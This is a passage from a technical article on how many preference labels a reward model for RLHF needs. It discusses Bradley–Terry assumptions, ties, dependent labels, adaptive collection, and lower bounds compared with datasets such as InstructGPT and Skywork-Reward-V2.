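| Share choosing the better response | Difference, logistic curve | Difference, normal curve |
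|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.62 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 |

A developer who doesn't know which curve is right therefore faces another error that more labels won't remove, this time on lopsided pairs.

Simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) show a similar bias. Fitting the standard Bradley–Terry curve to labels with other noise distributions biased one item's score by more than 0.16, but the estimated effects of the items' measured characteristics stayed unbiased. One of those distributions was logistic with a different spread, so part of the bias may come from the scores' unit of measurement. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), Kallus avoids choosing a curve by training the language model directly, and proves that the method converges even when the link between rewards and choices is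 unknown.

### Do people choose as the model assumes?

No choice curve can account for cyclic preferences, such as when people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every random utility model with independent, identical noise implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model.

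The evidence is especially relevant to developers who use language models as annotators. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether sampling noise could explain intransitive choices by language models, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. When asked whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No reward function can produce that cycle, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels gives the closest approximation, with some error remaining.

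A different approach is to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. One preference model assumes that people compare the points collected along each route, while another assumes that they compare regret, or how far each route falls short of the best possible decisions.

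The researchers tried three ways of making people's choices fit a chosen preference model. Displaying the relevant number beside each route worked for both models, but is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to calculate the number also brought their choices closer to both models. When participants then moved to a new game, the training still worked for points but not for regret, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and the work had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some models and settings.

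In the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants trained on points made choices that fitted the intended model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The study was more a test of which quantity people compare than of the shape of the choice curve. The researchers note that the distinction between points and regret largely disappears when people compare single responses from a language model. The results therefore show that an interface can change how people choose, but not that it can make their labels follow a logistic curve.

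### Ties and graded answers

Annotators often know more than a binary label records. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction, but chance could account for it because the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons.

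Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same as" and 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it in place of the binary label in the Bradley–Terry likelihood. They assume only that, for each pair, the numbers average to the true preference probability. Under this assumption, they prove that graded answers never increase the Rademacher complexity of the loss, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Upper bounds on the error grow with this complexity, so graded answers never weaken those bounds.

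How much ties help depends on how people use them. Suppose the true preference is 55%, and annotators answer "same as" 90% of the time and name the better response the other 10%. If a tie counts as half a vote, the average is still 55%. Nobody names the worse response, so one answer that isn't a tie shows which response is better. In the lower bound's hard case, about 7 answers per comparison would be enough, compared with about 45 binary votes. The formula d/(4ε²) does not apply to such labels.

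Real annotators sometimes choose the worse response even when they can declare a tie. Rao and Kupper's standard model of ties allows for this by assuming that people name a winner only when its lead seems large enough. Under that model, a tie option raises the information per label on near-ties by at most 19%, a maximum reached when a third of the answers are ties. The minimum number of labels therefore falls by at most 16%.

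Liu and colleagues used the optimistic kind of label in their experiments, because they simulated the answers with an existing reward model. A small Llama model trained on binary labels reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Three-level labels raised this to 80.2% and five-level labels to 81.0%. Accuracy barely changed on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and varied the share of ties, results on RewardBench were mixed, and training only on ties failed completely.

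People would also have to use the grades consistently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one company supplied annotators for the general, science and coding tasks, and their answers clustered at "better" for one response or the other. Another company supplied annotators for the multilingual tasks, and their answers clustered around a tie. The developers suspect that the companies trained people differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

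Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. A developer can test whether the instruction works by asking many other people to judge a sample of the pairs marked "slightly better". If only 60% of their judgments agree with the annotator's, the label should count as 0.6.

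## Correcting for labels that are not independent

The formula n = d/(4ε²) assumes that every label concerns an independent random comparison, which is rarely true of real preference data. The formula still holds for repeated prompts or annotators, adaptively chosen comparisons and a changing language model, if the error is an equal-weight average over the shattered comparisons. But when prompts or annotators repeat, the data must also include a minimum number of distinct prompts or annotators, no matter how many labels there are.

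The proof uses independence only to add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the labels. For dependent data, the chain rule splits the divergence of a dataset into one term for each choice of comparison and one for each label, where each term is an average divergence given everything collected before. The choice terms are zero because a developer who has seen the same earlier labels makes the same next choice whichever sign is true. Each label term is at most γ²/2 if people choose y with probability σ(Δ) regardless of earlier labels. The proof therefore still works when earlier labels affect which comparison comes next, as long as they don't affect how people answer it.

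### Several labels on one prompt

*Pointwise or Pairwise* uses the chain rule in this way for scalar ratings. It considers N_x random prompts with N_a rated responses each, or N = N_x·N_a ratings in total. In its hard case there are 2^d candidate reward functions, every rating is either 0 or the maximum R, and one of the two possible responses makes up only a share 1/C of the data. If N is at least Cd, then for any method of choosing responses there is a true reward for which the average loss is at least

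(1/48) · (R·√(Cd/N) + √(Ca)),

where a is the mean squared error of the best function in the class.

With R = 5, C = 16, d = 625 and a = 0, keeping the loss below 0.05 takes at least 43,400 ratings. The bound depends only on the total number of ratings, N, so the minimum is the same whether 43,400 prompts get one rating each or 434 prompts get 100 each. The second term doesn't shrink as N grows, because it comes from rewards that no function in the class can represent.

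The two datasets may still not be equally good. Suppose each of the d shattered comparisons belongs to a different prompt, and the developer draws N_x prompts at random. The draws miss any given prompt with probability (1 − 1/d)^N_x, which is about e^(−N_x/d). A method can do no better than chance on the sign of a comparison missing from its data, so its expected error there is at least γ. With γ = 2ε, the mean error exceeds ε unless N_x is at least about 0.69d.

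For d = 625, the developer therefore needs at least 433 prompts. Collecting all 15,625 labels on 100 random prompts would leave a mean error of at least 0.17 logits, and further labels on those prompts would not reduce it. If each prompt has K responses, the number of prompts needed can fall by a factor of up to K − 1, because each prompt can supply up to K − 1 shattered comparisons, which contain no cycle.

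The upper bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* also separate prompts from ratings. If the reward class is a finite list of functions with values up to F, and the rating noise has standard deviation s, fitting the differences between ratings on the same prompt gives a mean squared error of order

(F²/N_x + (s² + F·R)/N) · log(number of functions).

More ratings per prompt reduce only the second term. But for linear rewards, the whole error shrinks with N if the true reward is in the class and the prompts are numerous and varied enough to cover the feature directions. Extra responses to old prompts are then about as useful as new prompts.

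Ratings on one prompt also share the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, b(x). This can mislead a developer who fits the ratings directly. Suppose type A responses are worth 1 point and type B responses 0 on every prompt, and every response to an easy prompt gets 6 extra points. If three quarters of the A responses are to hard prompts and three quarters of the B responses are to easy ones, A averages 2.5 points and B averages 4.5. In the paper's version of this case, the reward class can't represent b(x), and the direct fit ranks B above A no matter how many ratings it is given. Fitting differences within each prompt gives the right order as soon as one prompt has responses of both types.

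The paper compares the two methods on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The ratings came from three existing reward models, not people. The researchers fitted linear heads on 800 of the prompts, using between 2 and 512 rated responses per prompt. With 64 or more responses per prompt, fitting differences led to better choices under all three reward models. At 512 responses, the average loss was 10%, 13% and 24% lower than with a direct fit.

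In a simulation with 200 prompts and 8 ratings per prompt, the direct fit lost slightly less reward when b(x) was zero and the responses that matter rarely appeared under the same prompt, because differences then carry little of the signal. Adding even a moderate b(x) reversed the result.

Splitting a ranking into comparisons creates stronger dependence. The six comparisons from a ranking of four responses constrain one another, so the chain-rule argument can't treat each of them as a separate label. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a ranking of four nearly equal responses carries as much Fisher information as 3.8 independent comparisons. A developer who counts six labels per ranking should therefore divide the count by about 1.6 before comparing it with the bound.

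### Many labels from one annotator

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average reward difference over a population, and individuals deviate from that average with variance τ². Even if A annotators give enough labels for the developer to know each person's reward difference exactly, the average over these A people has a mean squared error of τ²/A, which only more annotators can reduce. If the deviations are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 0.8·τ/√A, and no method can guarantee a smaller error without prior knowledge of the population average. Keeping this error within a tolerance of ε = 0.1 therefore takes at least 64 annotators when τ = 1 logit and 16 when τ = 0.5.

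The minimum of d/(4ε²) labels also applies here. Giving a method every annotator's exact deviation could only help it. The labels would then be independent, and each would still have a divergence of at most γ²/2, because that limit holds at any threshold.

Survey statisticians measure the effect of repeated labels from the same people with the design effect. If each annotator gives m labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over all labels is larger than for independent labels by a factor of

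1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of labels by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent labels. The table shows the result for 200 annotators and ρ = 0.02.

| Labels per annotator | Total labels | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.98 | 5,100 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 10.98 | 9,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.98 | 9,900 |

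The last column cannot exceed A/ρ, which is 10,000 here. Even a correlation of 0.02 means that, near a tie, individual preferences vary with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, or about 0.28 logits.

The design effect applies only to averages in which an annotator's deviation pushes all their labels the same way. One example is the share of labels that favour the longer response, which a developer might use to estimate the reward for length. But if 25 different people vote on a single pair to estimate its reward difference, m is 1 for that pair and the design effect is 1, even if each of them labels 499 other pairs. The lower bound's hard case consists of hundreds of such unrelated comparisons, so multiplying the whole formula by 11 would be a mistake. If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, a habit of picking the first one cancels on average, since it pushes half the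 labels each way.

Differences between annotators also distort the pooled labels. If the average reward difference is 1 logit and individuals deviate from it with τ = 1, about 70% of labels favour the better response, instead of 73%. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels then gives 0.83 logits. Adding annotators doesn't remove this error, because it comes from averaging probabilities instead of rewards. The developer has to model the variation between annotators to correct for it.

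### One reward function per person

A developer can try to learn the differences between annotators instead of treating them as noise. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each annotator a separate reward function. A shared function reduces the features of a response to k numbers, and each annotator has their own k weights for those numbers. All the annotators' labels help to learn the shared function, provided that their weights are diverse enough to cover all k directions. If each annotator gives too few labels to estimate their own weights, the developer can group annotators into clusters and fit one reward model to each cluster.

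A developer who needs a single model can fit a model for each annotator and then combine them using rules from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. But annotators who know this may exaggerate their preferences to pull the result towards their own view. Park and colleagues propose a payment scheme under which each annotator does best by reporting honestly.

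Learning a separate reward function for each person takes many labels. If people's weights are unrelated and all k weights are large enough to count, the combined class shatters k comparisons per person. The developer then needs an average of at least k/(4ε²) labels per person, even if the shared function is already known. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 250 labels per person, or 50,000 for 200 people. Without a shared function, a separate head for each person with 4,096 features and S = 5 would need 15,625 labels per person.

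### Choosing comparisons in the light of earlier labels

A developer who collects labels adaptively can spend them where they expect to learn most. For the lower bound, let v_i be the average number of labels on comparison i, where the average covers both the random signs and the labels. By the chain rule, the dataset's divergence between the two signs of comparison i is at most v_i·γ²/2, and the expected error on that comparison is at least

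γ(1 − (γ/2)√v_i).

The v_i add up to n, and the square root grows more and more slowly, so the sum of √v_i is largest when every comparison gets n/d labels. The mean error over the d comparisons is therefore at least γ(1 − (γ/2)√(n/d)), as for random collection, and n ≥ d/(4ε²) follows as before. For example, with γ = 0.2, giving every comparison 25 labels leads to a lower bound of 0.1 on the mean error. Giving half the comparisons 50 labels and the rest none raises the bound to 0.13.

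Adaptive collection can still reduce the number of labels by a constant factor. In the hard case with 625 comparisons and ε = 0.1, a developer who collects the same number of votes on every comparison needs about 45 for each. If the developer instead stops collecting votes on a comparison once one response leads by five or six, about 28 are enough on average. This reduces the total from roughly 28,100 labels to 17,300, which is close to the minimum of 15,625.

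The saving can be much larger when informative comparisons are rare. Simon's bound has an extra factor of 1/α, where α is the share of inputs on which the model may be wrong, because random collection wastes most labels on inputs whose answer is already clear. Suppose only one comparison in ten has an unknown sign. Collecting 25 votes on each of 625 such comparisons takes about 156,000 labels if the developer samples at random, but only 15,625 if the developer can pick those comparisons out. The developer can often do this without labels by checking where the functions in the reward class disagree.

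Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this check into an algorithm. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the training procedure needs a response's reward, measured relative to one fixed reference response, the algorithm tests whether all the functions in the set give nearly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without collecting new labels. If not, people compare the response with the reference many times, and the algorithm drops the functions that don't fit the result.

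The number of times this can happen depends on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, for each new input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ clearly on the new one. For linear rewards, it is about the number of features p, up to logarithms. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of human labels is at most of order p²/(ζ²η²), again up to logarithms, where ζ is the smallest slope of σ and η is the accuracy that the training procedure requires of each reward. The number of labels doesn't grow with the number of responses used in training.

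Zhan and colleagues reach a bound of the same form without adaptive labelling. Their algorithm repeatedly selects two policies whose average features differ in the direction that earlier selections cover least. It selects all the pairs before requesting any labels, so people can label them in parallel. For these two upper bounds, waiting for labels before choosing more pairs therefore does not improve the growth rate. Both exceed the lower bound by a factor of about p, apart from their dependence on the slope. This may be partly because they guarantee a near-optimal policy, which is a stronger guarantee than a small average error on labelled pairs.

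Zhan and colleagues also show that the factor 1/ζ² can be much smaller if people compare single actions instead of long sequences of actions. The factor then depends only on how much reward one bad action can lose when the best possible actions follow it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a rate in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that at first seems to contradict the lower bound. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the original language model, refits the reward model, and trains the next policy on the fitted model without adjusting it. The total loss after T rounds grows only as log T. With a fixed dataset that covers the best policy well, order 1/v labels suffice for a loss of v, whereas the lower bound for reward differences grows as 1/ε².

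The rates 1/v and 1/ε² agree because v grows with the square of ε near the best policy. Here ε is the error in the reward, and v is the resulting loss in an objective equal to the true reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. With β = 1 and two responses that were equally likely at first, estimating a true difference of 1 logit as 1.1 gives a loss of about 0.001, and estimating it as 1.2 gives a loss of nearly 0.004. A requirement of order 1/v labels is therefore also of order 1/ε².

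The penalty also makes this simple method work. For rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps the best policy's probability for each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the original model, so the original model's responses cover the best policy. This ratio is at most 2.7 when β = 1 but can reach 22,000 when β = 0.1, and the bound that Wu and colleagues prove for general preferences grows by the same factor.

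### Inputs that drift during training

When a developer collects labels in rounds, each on the latest model's responses, the minimum of d/(4ε²) labels can apply to the last round alone. If the features of the final model's comparisons are unrelated to those of all earlier comparisons, labels from earlier rounds provide no information about the final comparisons. In the example with d = 625, all 15,625 labels must then come from the last round, so five rounds of equal size require 78,125 labels in total.

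Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning*, make no assumption about how the inputs change. They treat learning as a game where an opponent picks an input and its label, and the learner must predict the label before seeing it. The learner's regret is its total error minus the total error of the best function in the class. This setting is harsher than drift in RLHF, where nobody picks inputs to cause mistakes, but it shows what a method can guarantee when nothing limits the drift.

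The sequential fat-shattering dimension of Rakhlin and colleagues uses a tree instead of a set. Each node holds an input and a threshold, and has one branch for "above" and one for "below", so the next input can depend on all the earlier answers. A class γ-shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class is at least γ on the required side of the threshold at every node. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class γ-shatters. Rakhlin and colleagues state the scale as a full width, which is 2γ here.

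If all nodes at the same depth hold the same input and threshold, the definition reduces to the ordinary one. The sequential dimension is therefore never smaller than the ordinary dimension, but it can be much larger. For example, the step functions on the interval [0, 1] that jump from 0 to 1 at some cut-off have ordinary dimension 1, because the value can't be 1 at a smaller number and 0 at a larger one. But they shatter trees of any depth. The first node holds the input ½. If the value there is 1, the next node holds ¼, and if it is 0, the next node holds ¾. Each value halves the interval that contains the cut-off, so every path through the tree is consistent with some cut-off. The sequential dimension is therefore infinite at every scale up to γ = ½.

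The same tree describes a binary search. A developer who chooses which of the 1,023 possible inputs to label can find the cut-off with 10 noise-free answers. But if an opponent chooses the inputs, the learner can be wrong 10 times in a row, because both answers remain possible at every node. The order of the inputs therefore matters greatly for this class, even though learning it takes few labels when inputs are independent. Rakhlin and colleagues note that the class is learnable in the game if the functions rise along a ramp of limited slope instead of jumping.

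For functions and labels between −1 and 1, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that an opponent can force an average regret after T rounds of at least

(γ/√2) · √(min(D, T)/T),

where D is the sequential dimension at scale γ. If D is infinite, the average regret stays above 0.7γ forever. If D is finite at every scale, some method brings the average regret to zero. The errors here are absolute errors, so the result suits ratings better than preference labels.

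For linear rewards, the sequential dimension is at most (BL/γ)², the same limit as for the ordinary dimension. The coin-toss proof for the ordinary dimension still works when each feature vector and threshold depends on the earlier tosses, because each new toss is independent of the earlier ones. The linear head with 4,096 features and S = 5 has ordinary and sequential dimensions of 625 at γ = 0.2. Drift can make old labels irrelevant for this head, but it doesn't increase either dimension.

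### The gapped dimension

These lower bounds are for absolute error. Squared error is harder because ordinary shattering doesn't limit how far a function may be from its threshold, and large deviations can make the proof fail. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity*, solve this with a stricter definition. Each input gets two values at least α apart, and for every way of choosing one value per input, some function must come within β of the chosen values. They credit an earlier paper with the definition for ordinary sets and add a version for trees.

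They show that for convex classes, the gapped dimension is at least as large as the ordinary dimension at the same full width, which agrees with the earlier lemma on exact values. For other classes, the gapped dimension can be smaller, but only by logarithmic factors if the scale also changes by a constant factor. In one of their examples, the gapped dimension is 1 while the ordinary dimension grows as log₂(1/α).

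The proof for convex classes doesn't work for trees, because it averages two functions that follow different branches on a tree and so are evaluated at different inputs.

A large gapped dimension doesn't guarantee near-ties, since the two values may be much further apart than α. For example, the dimension is large for the earlier class with differences of +5 or −5 logits, where repeated labels are unnecessary. For preference labels, the factor 1/ε² in the minimum therefore still depends on convexity or some other source of near-ties.

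Jia and colleagues apply their dimension to a game where the learner knows all the inputs in advance and the opponent controls only the labels. If the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within α grows as α^(−p), the total squared-error regret over n labels grows at least as fast as n^(p/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by n gives the average regret, and reducing that to ε² takes at least on the order of 1/ε^(p+2) labels.

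This growth rate matches d/ε² when d grows as 1/ε^p. For linear rewards with limited weights and enough features, p is 2 and the minimum grows as 1/ε⁴, as in the calculation for S = 5. For non-decreasing rewards, p is 1 and the minimum grows as 1/ε³, as does Simon's bound for a fixed share α. However, the opponent may use labels between −2 and 2 while the functions stay between −1 and 1, so the result doesn't cover a game in which the true reward belongs to the class.

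### A minimum without sampling assumptions

The chain-rule argument fails if annotators copy one another, or if their answers depend on earlier labels in some unknown way. Kearns and Schapire's limit of one bit per binary label holds even then. Suppose d signs come from fair coin tosses and a method has to get three quarters of them right on average. By a standard result of information theory, it needs at least

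1 + ¼·log₂(¼) + ¾·log₂(¾) ≈ 0.19

bits per sign, and so at least 0.19d labels. This is close to Kearns and Schapire's figure of 0.18d.

To apply this to a reward model, we take any d comparisons that the difference class γ-shatters and use the coin tosses to set the pattern. If the fitted reward difference is on the wrong side of a threshold, its error is at least γ, so a mean error of at most γ/4 means at most a quarter of the signs are wrong. Setting γ = 4ε gives a minimum of 0.19·fat(4ε) labels. The class doesn't have to be convex, and the labels don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

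For the linear head with ε = 0.1, the resulting minimum is 30 labels if S = 5 and 472 if S = 20, compared with 15,625 and 102,400 under the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the difference arises because a label on a near-tie carries far less than one bit. Graded answers can carry more than one bit each, which lowers the minimum further, to about 0.07d answers on a six-point scale.

The count also assumes that the developer learns about the true reward only from the labels. Written comments can each carry many bits. The choice of comparisons can also reveal preferences if the person choosing them already knows the true reward, for example when users submit only the pairs where they disliked the first response.

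## Comparing the bound with reward models trained in practice

Developers have trained reward models on as few as 7,000 comparisons and as many as 26 million. A lower bound for the whole network would require billions of comparisons, while the bound for a linear head is often smaller than the datasets developers already have. To get a more useful number, a developer can measure the fat-shattering dimension on real comparisons.

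### InstructGPT and its annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Splitting these rankings into pairs gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of four nearly equal responses is worth 3.8 independent comparisons, and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3. The dataset is therefore equivalent to between 126,000 and 407,000 independent comparisons.

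The overlap also caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and made the model more accurate on new data.

The finished reward model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether it had learned more than the preferences of particular annotators by splitting the annotators into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

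The annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which limits how high these figures can be. The best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. It is 72.6% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if the majority is the same size on every pair. The reward model's accuracy could therefore be close to the best possible or 11 points below it.

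The number of annotators may have limited accuracy more than the number of labels. If individual reward differences vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 1 logit, estimating that average from 40 annotators leaves a mean error of about 0.13 logits, no matter how many rankings each annotator completes.

### Votes and AI labels

Recent datasets are much larger, but few of their labels come from paid annotators. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million comparisons. The preferred answer in each pair is the one with more net upvotes. These are human judgements, but each label combines several people's votes, so its noise need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

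For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. The first stage produced about 1 million pairs. Annotators checked some labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs without human help. People therefore checked at most about 1 million of the 26 million pairs.

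The best model that Liu and colleagues trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and scores 96.4% on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to score the only correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues' model came first with 84.1%. Part of the drop comes from having to beat three wrong responses instead of one, since a model that beats each wrong response 94.4% of the time, independently, beats all three only 84.1% of the time.

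Disagreement between annotators puts a low ceiling on the InstructGPT figures but not on these scores, because Malik and colleagues checked most answers against something more objective than personal preference. For example, they used a program to test whether a response avoids the letter "u".

Solving n = d/(4ε²) for ε gives the smallest mean error the formula allows for each dataset. The table lists these errors for a linear head with 4,096 features and a largest reward difference of S = 5 logits. The calculation treats every label as an independent Bradley–Terry choice, which makes the larger datasets look better than they are. The table also includes two datasets that Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

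| Dataset | Source of labels | Comparisons | Smallest mean error not ruled out (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 7,000 | 0.12 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| InstructGPT | Human rankings | 126,000 to 407,000 (equivalent) | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| *WorldPM* | Human votes | 15 million | 0.008 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Mostly AI | 26 million | 0.006 |

HelpSteer2 is the only dataset too small for a tolerance of 0.1 logits. For the two largest datasets, the formula rules out only tolerances smaller than any developer needs.

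### Measured learning curves

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes as the same kind of data increases. For human comparisons of helpfulness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the fit

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds half a point. The formula can't hold for ever, because disagreement between annotators limits accuracy. It also didn't carry over to a dataset of compared summaries, where the curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

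Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster.

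Gao and colleagues also found that four passes over the same data were no better than one, while four times as much new data helped substantially. Malik and colleagues later found that more than one pass can help. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained no noise, because they always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The factor 1/ε² in the lower bound therefore doesn't apply to that experiment.

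*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It measures the gain in gold reward when a developer optimises against the fitted reward model, which is closer to the loss of true reward than to the misranking rate. One type of formula, combining a square root and a logarithm, fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods.

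The datasets in that experiment ranged from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. Because labels and prompts increased together, the curve doesn't show how much each helped, although the lower bound sets a separate minimum for each.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the StackExchange votes and found that the shape of the curve depended on the test.

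- On tests with well-written but flawed responses, the loss fell as a power of the number of votes for every model size.
- On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them and the smallest model on none.
- On tests of subjective preference, more votes didn't reduce the loss for any model.

The researchers attribute the flat curves partly to style. With more training, the models relied less on length, but many of the subjective test labels favour long answers. Correcting for style made the largest model better than the middle one, but more votes still didn't help. A likely explanation is that StackExchange voters and the people or models behind the test labels have different reward functions. Labels from one group can't remove this difference, and the lower bound assumes no such difference exists.

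Label quality also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained on 12 million additional uncurated pairs, the model was no better than their initial one. With curated pairs, scores rose steadily. In a test of one round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and human curation added 2.3. This is what we would expect if many of the original labels share errors, which don't average out.

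About 290,000 pairs from an early version of the curated data were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The number of pairs understates the judgements involved, because the developers selected them with the help of other reward models and language models, which had learned from many more labels.

### Why success doesn't refute the bound for the whole network

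A ReLU network with about 7 billion weights can shatter 364 billion inputs. If these are responses, two for each prompt, they form 182 billion shattered comparisons. Even the weakest lower bound requires about 0.19 labels per shattered comparison, or 35 billion labels in total. This is over 1,300 times as many as Liu and colleagues used. The exact dimension of a transformer is unknown, but a bound that grows with the number of weights times the depth would require more labels than any existing dataset contains.

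The bound is still correct because it concerns the hardest reward function in the class, and human preferences are much more regular than that. Wang and colleagues trained one model on votes from all of StackExchange and another only on votes from its mathematics board. The models correctly predicted 62.8% and 62.9%, respectively, of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots on any subject. Much of what the second model learned from votes on mathematics answers evidently applies to other subjects.

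The experiments of Gao and colleagues also suggest that a network's capacity does not determine how many labels it needs. A model with a thousand times as many parameters needed about the same number of comparisons to beat chance. If capacity determined the number, the larger model should have needed far more.

Pretraining is the likely reason. A developer starts from a language model and changes it for a limited number of steps, rather than searching through everything the network could compute. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse this kind of short training for direct preference optimization. They first consider the case where the language model's features are fixed, so that each training example changes the reward margin on a new prompt at a rate proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' feature vectors. If pretraining has given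 similar prompts similar feature vectors, one label changes the predictions for all of them in the same direction. A function that gives unrelated answers to similar prompts is still in the class, but short training is unlikely to reach it.

Im and Li prove that a model trained this way ranks most new pairs correctly if these features meet certain conditions, which depend on how many distinct concepts the preferences involve and how similar the responses are in structure. Their theorem gives an upper bound on ranking errors in a favourable case, so it shows how a reward model can succeed but doesn't give a minimum number of labels.

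Earlier training on preferences narrows the search further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on three datasets, both with and without first training it on forum votes.

| Fine-tuning data | Comparisons | Human preferences, without and with votes | Mathematics, without and with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8%, 66.7% | 69.9%, 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1%, 66.9% | 72.8%, 78.2% |
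| RLHFlow mixture | 800,000 | 68.1%, 68.9% | 79.4%, 83.0% |

A model first trained on votes did better on both tests with 7,000 comparisons than a model without that training did with 100,000. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the rows don't form a clean learning curve. Comparing results within each row is more reliable.

To replace the bound for the whole network with a smaller one, a developer would have to identify the class of functions that training reaches. Upper bounds may not require this. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) studies yes-or-no functions grouped into many classes. Its method performs nearly as well as the best class, with an error that depends on that class's VC dimension on the actual data, which can be finite even when the ordinary VC dimension is infinite. The method works without advance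 knowledge of which class is best, but its guarantee weakens as the number of different ways the classes behave on a sample grows. Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent result for reward differences.

### Why the bound for a linear head can be too low

The bound for a linear head, by contrast, is too low to be informative. With S = 5 and a tolerance of 0.5 logits, it is 25 labels, which every real dataset meets. Having more labels than the minimum doesn't show that a reward model is accurate.

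The bound also counts only the labels needed to find the right weights for fixed features. If the features can't express the true reward, some error will remain however many labels are added. Wang and colleagues' smallest model failed on every test with a checkable answer after 15 million comparisons, probably not because it had too few labels. When a developer trains the whole network, the labels also have to improve the features, which may take many more labels.

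But the same bound can be too high for a particular dataset, because real comparisons may not include the orthogonal feature vectors it relies on.

### The margin-adapted dimension

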